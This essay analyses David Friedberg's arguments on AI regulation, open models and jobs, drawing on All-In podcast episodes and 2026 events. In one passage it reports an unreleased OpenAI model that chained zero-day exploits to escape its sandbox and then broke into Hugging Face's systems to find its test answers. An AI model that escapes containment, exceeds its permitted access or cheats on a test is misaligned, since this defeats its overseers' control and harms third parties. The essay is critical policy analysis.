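His fullest example was fertiliser. European farmers in the nineteenth century relied on guano, the bird droppings that clipper ships collected from islands off South America. As supplies dwindled, people feared mass starvation. Then chemists invented the Haber-Bosch process, which makes fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, and the population soared. The example shows technology solving a problem that looked hopeless, but it is a poor example of needless fear, because the alarm helped to get the problem solved. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned in a famous speech that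 the world would run short of wheat, and urged his colleagues to find a way of using nitrogen from the air.

Several other items on the list were real disasters. Plague killed roughly a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and COVID killed millions. Any generation that can write such a list has survived everything on it, so the list can't show that the next danger is survivable.

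Williamson objected that AI might be different in kind, because of the work it could displace and the power it could give a few very rich people. Friedberg replied that all technology starts with a few owners and then spreads. People once feared that Cisco, whose switches carried internet traffic, would control everything. He thought people were making the same mistake about Nvidia and Google.

Friedberg was repeating his 2023 argument about technology moving outward from the centre, with newer evidence. He said people could now run open models on a Mac at home. He also cited an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, in which AI agents spent a weekend improving a language model. Friedberg said the result beat what ChatGPT had offered not very long before. He greatly exaggerated, because Karpathy's model was small and about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in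 2019.

Friedberg's medical example, CAR-T therapy, weakens his case against pre-release approval for AI. In this treatment, doctors take immune cells out of a patient, reprogram them to attack a cancer and put them back. He expected the cost to fall from millions of dollars to perhaps $5,000. But every CAR-T treatment on the American market had to pass an FDA review first, so if the therapy spreads as he expects, it will have spread under a similar requirement.

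Friedberg said that government attempts to stop technology had "never worked", except with "a limited resource like uranium". He cited a New York measure against AI tools that give medical or legal advice, and asked why he wouldn't just download a model and use it for legal questions at home. That is a strong objection to the measure as he described it, but his exception for uranium could also cover the advanced chips needed to train AI models.

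He would presumably answer that AI will need fewer of them. He told Williamson that startups were cutting the cost of a model's output a thousandfold, and that a $100 billion data centre might prove unnecessary. This is plausible for running a model of a given standard, but less so for training the strongest one, because a lab that finds a cheaper method can spend the savings on a bigger model.

Friedberg made one new concession, that too much change too fast might break the social order. He said this was "probably the phase that we're in right now", and that people whose expectations shift too quickly "want to put a brake on things". In 2023 he had blamed the demand for regulation on people with assets to protect. Now he applied much the same explanation to the whole West, which he thought had more to lose from AI than China did. But if change can come fast enough to break the social order,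 it is sensible to want to slow it down.

Friedberg relied more on history when discussing jobs than he had in the March episode, when he conceded that AI had unique capabilities. He said cars put stable owners out of business but then led to mechanics, motels, petrol stations and new towns along the highways. He imagined that anyone, even someone who didn't know how to make a bicycle, might keep a robot in the garage that ordered parts, built custom bicycles and posted them to customers.

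Every neighbour could start the same business, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of the parts. Buyers would benefit, but the owner might not make a living. Williamson also objected that some people aren't self-starters. Friedberg thought everyone had some initiative and that schools, employers and governments had suppressed it. As evidence he cited the people who now earn money on TikTok, Instagram and Etsy, most of whom nobody would have expected to do so. This shows that initiative is more common than it seemed, but not that everyone has enough of it to replace a salary.

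### The labs' own letter, July 2026

On 31 July 2026 Friedberg gave his opinion of another open letter about slowing AI, *Pacing the Frontier*. Almost 1,300 employees of the leading labs had signed it, including most of Anthropic's leadership, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The labs were now asking for a way to slow down later, whereas the 2023 signatories had asked them to stop at once.

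In All-In's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs* (2026), Calacanis introduced the letter alongside an incident at OpenAI, which had been testing an unreleased model in a sandbox. The model got onto the internet by chaining together several zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to its test. Altman said OpenAI had paused training and might have to pace its development to give society time to adapt.

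Calacanis asked Friedberg whether the signatories were sincere. Friedberg said he knew the labs' leaders only as acquaintances, and accused them of "outrageous self importance" for concluding that only they could protect people from the powerful technology they had built. He said humanity didn't need "one Moses that takes us across the desert", because it had always found ways to defend itself against new technology.

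The other hosts were more cynical. Sacks called the letter "performative" and offered five motives for it, from virtue signalling to a wish to disguise the two companies' dominance of the market, though he accepted that some of the engineers believed what they were saying. Palihapitiya called it an elegant attempt at regulatory capture, a marked change from 2023, when he had wanted an FDA for AI.

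Friedberg thought the labs sincerely believed that only they could guide humanity, and therefore wanted to "guide the regulation" as well as submit to it. He didn't think regulatory capture was their strategy. This is fairer than Sacks's explanation and a more useful warning, because sincere people can also write rules that suit their own company. It only partly fits the letter, though. The signatories included staff at DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines, and the letter asked for an international effort, which people who want to be the only judges don't usually do.

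His confidence in humanity's defences is harder to accept. He listed the defenders as experts in cyber defence and biodefence, computer scientists, open-source developers and, somewhat surprisingly, regulators. Much of the protection people have from dangerous cars, drugs and aeroplanes comes from rules that manufacturers must meet before they sell their products. If regulators are part of the defence, that history supports some government control in advance.

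The break-in at Hugging Face also raises a problem for the outcome-based law Friedberg proposed in 2023, because no criminal had chosen the target, although a court might hold OpenAI responsible. It raises another for Palihapitiya's earlier plan to test models in a sandbox, since this model got out of one. Of the 2023 proposals, only a halt to training would have come early enough to prevent the break-in.

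Palihapitiya now expected such attacks to become impossible. He said that humans had written most existing software and made mistakes in it, and that these flaws would disappear once AI wrote the code, perhaps by 2028 to 2030. Even if he is right, that leaves several years in which the models can find flaws faster than people can repair them.

Friedberg discussed AI safety and transparency again on 21 August, in an episode that also covered self-regulatory organisations. The short description on the All-In Podcast's website doesn't include his argument.

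### Foreign competition and open models

Friedberg predicted in 2023 that AI work would continue abroad if the United States slowed down, and that models would spread until nobody could oversee them. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives him a good deal of support. Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

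The Future of Life Institute had argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That argument would no longer hold for a pause by American labs alone, because Moonshot would pass them about halfway through if it kept up its pace.

But Raschka's estimate describes December 2026, so it can't show that a pause in March 2023 would have failed. It also doesn't show how quickly Moonshot would improve if no lab were ahead of it. Followers can copy published methods and train on a leading model's answers, and a halt would leave them with less to copy. The gap is probably wider than three months anyway, because labs have stronger models that they haven't released, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. Even among released models, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

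Friedberg had already rejected the idea that Chinese labs got this far by stealing. In the July episode he said that many of their researchers had earned doctorates at American universities, and that they were making their own breakthroughs. He may well be right about their talent, but talented researchers can also learn from a competitor's model.

His prediction that models would move onto people's own devices has only partly come true. Calacanis said in the same episode that nine out of ten startups he talked to were working with open models, and that Kimi cost his team 80 to 90 per cent less. But he described using it through OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose which company runs the model. The weights are free to copy, but much of the computation still happens in someone else's data centre. A government could regulate those companies, though it couldn't stop a determined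 user from running the model privately.

Sacks described a shortage of computing power so severe that new competitors might struggle to get any. This shortage makes chips look more like Friedberg's uranium than like ordinary software. Friedberg worried that if China caught up on models, its lead in electricity production would give it the advantage "in every which way". In April he had said data centres wouldn't have much to do with the benefits of AI. He could reconcile the two statements by pointing out that robots also need power, but he was now treating a physical resource as decisive.

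### Self-imposed pauses and proposed limits

Sacks said in July that if the labs wanted to slow down they should "just do it", but predicted they wouldn't. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

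So a leading lab can stop while its rivals carry on. But the lab stopped for less than two weeks, to deal with a particular failure, and could expect to lose little ground. It didn't have to trust Anthropic to stop too, or inspect a data centre in China. Friedberg's main doubt in 2023 was whether countries could coordinate, which a halt by one company doesn't test.

On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

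They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which fits Friedberg's complaint that the labs want to guide their own regulation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

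This is more cooperation than Friedberg expected in 2023. The two companies are discussing how to define "power," which the pause letter left undefined, but they have not agreed on a limit. An agreement between them would not bind Moonshot.

### Crime under existing law

Friedberg wanted the law to punish hacking and fraud but leave AI tools unregulated. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Hacking was already a crime, so the threat of punishment didn't deter these attackers, though there would presumably have been more of them without it.

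Some of the attackers used cheap open models, much as Friedberg had warned when he said criminals wouldn't submit their models for review. Others bought access to AI models from illicit resellers, and the companies running those models can cut off that access.

The centre also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On this evidence, Friedberg's faith in ordinary defences looks reasonable. So does Calacanis's fear in the April episode that AI would let criminals do much more of what they already did, because many organisations don't follow good security practice and cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to target organisations that were once too small.
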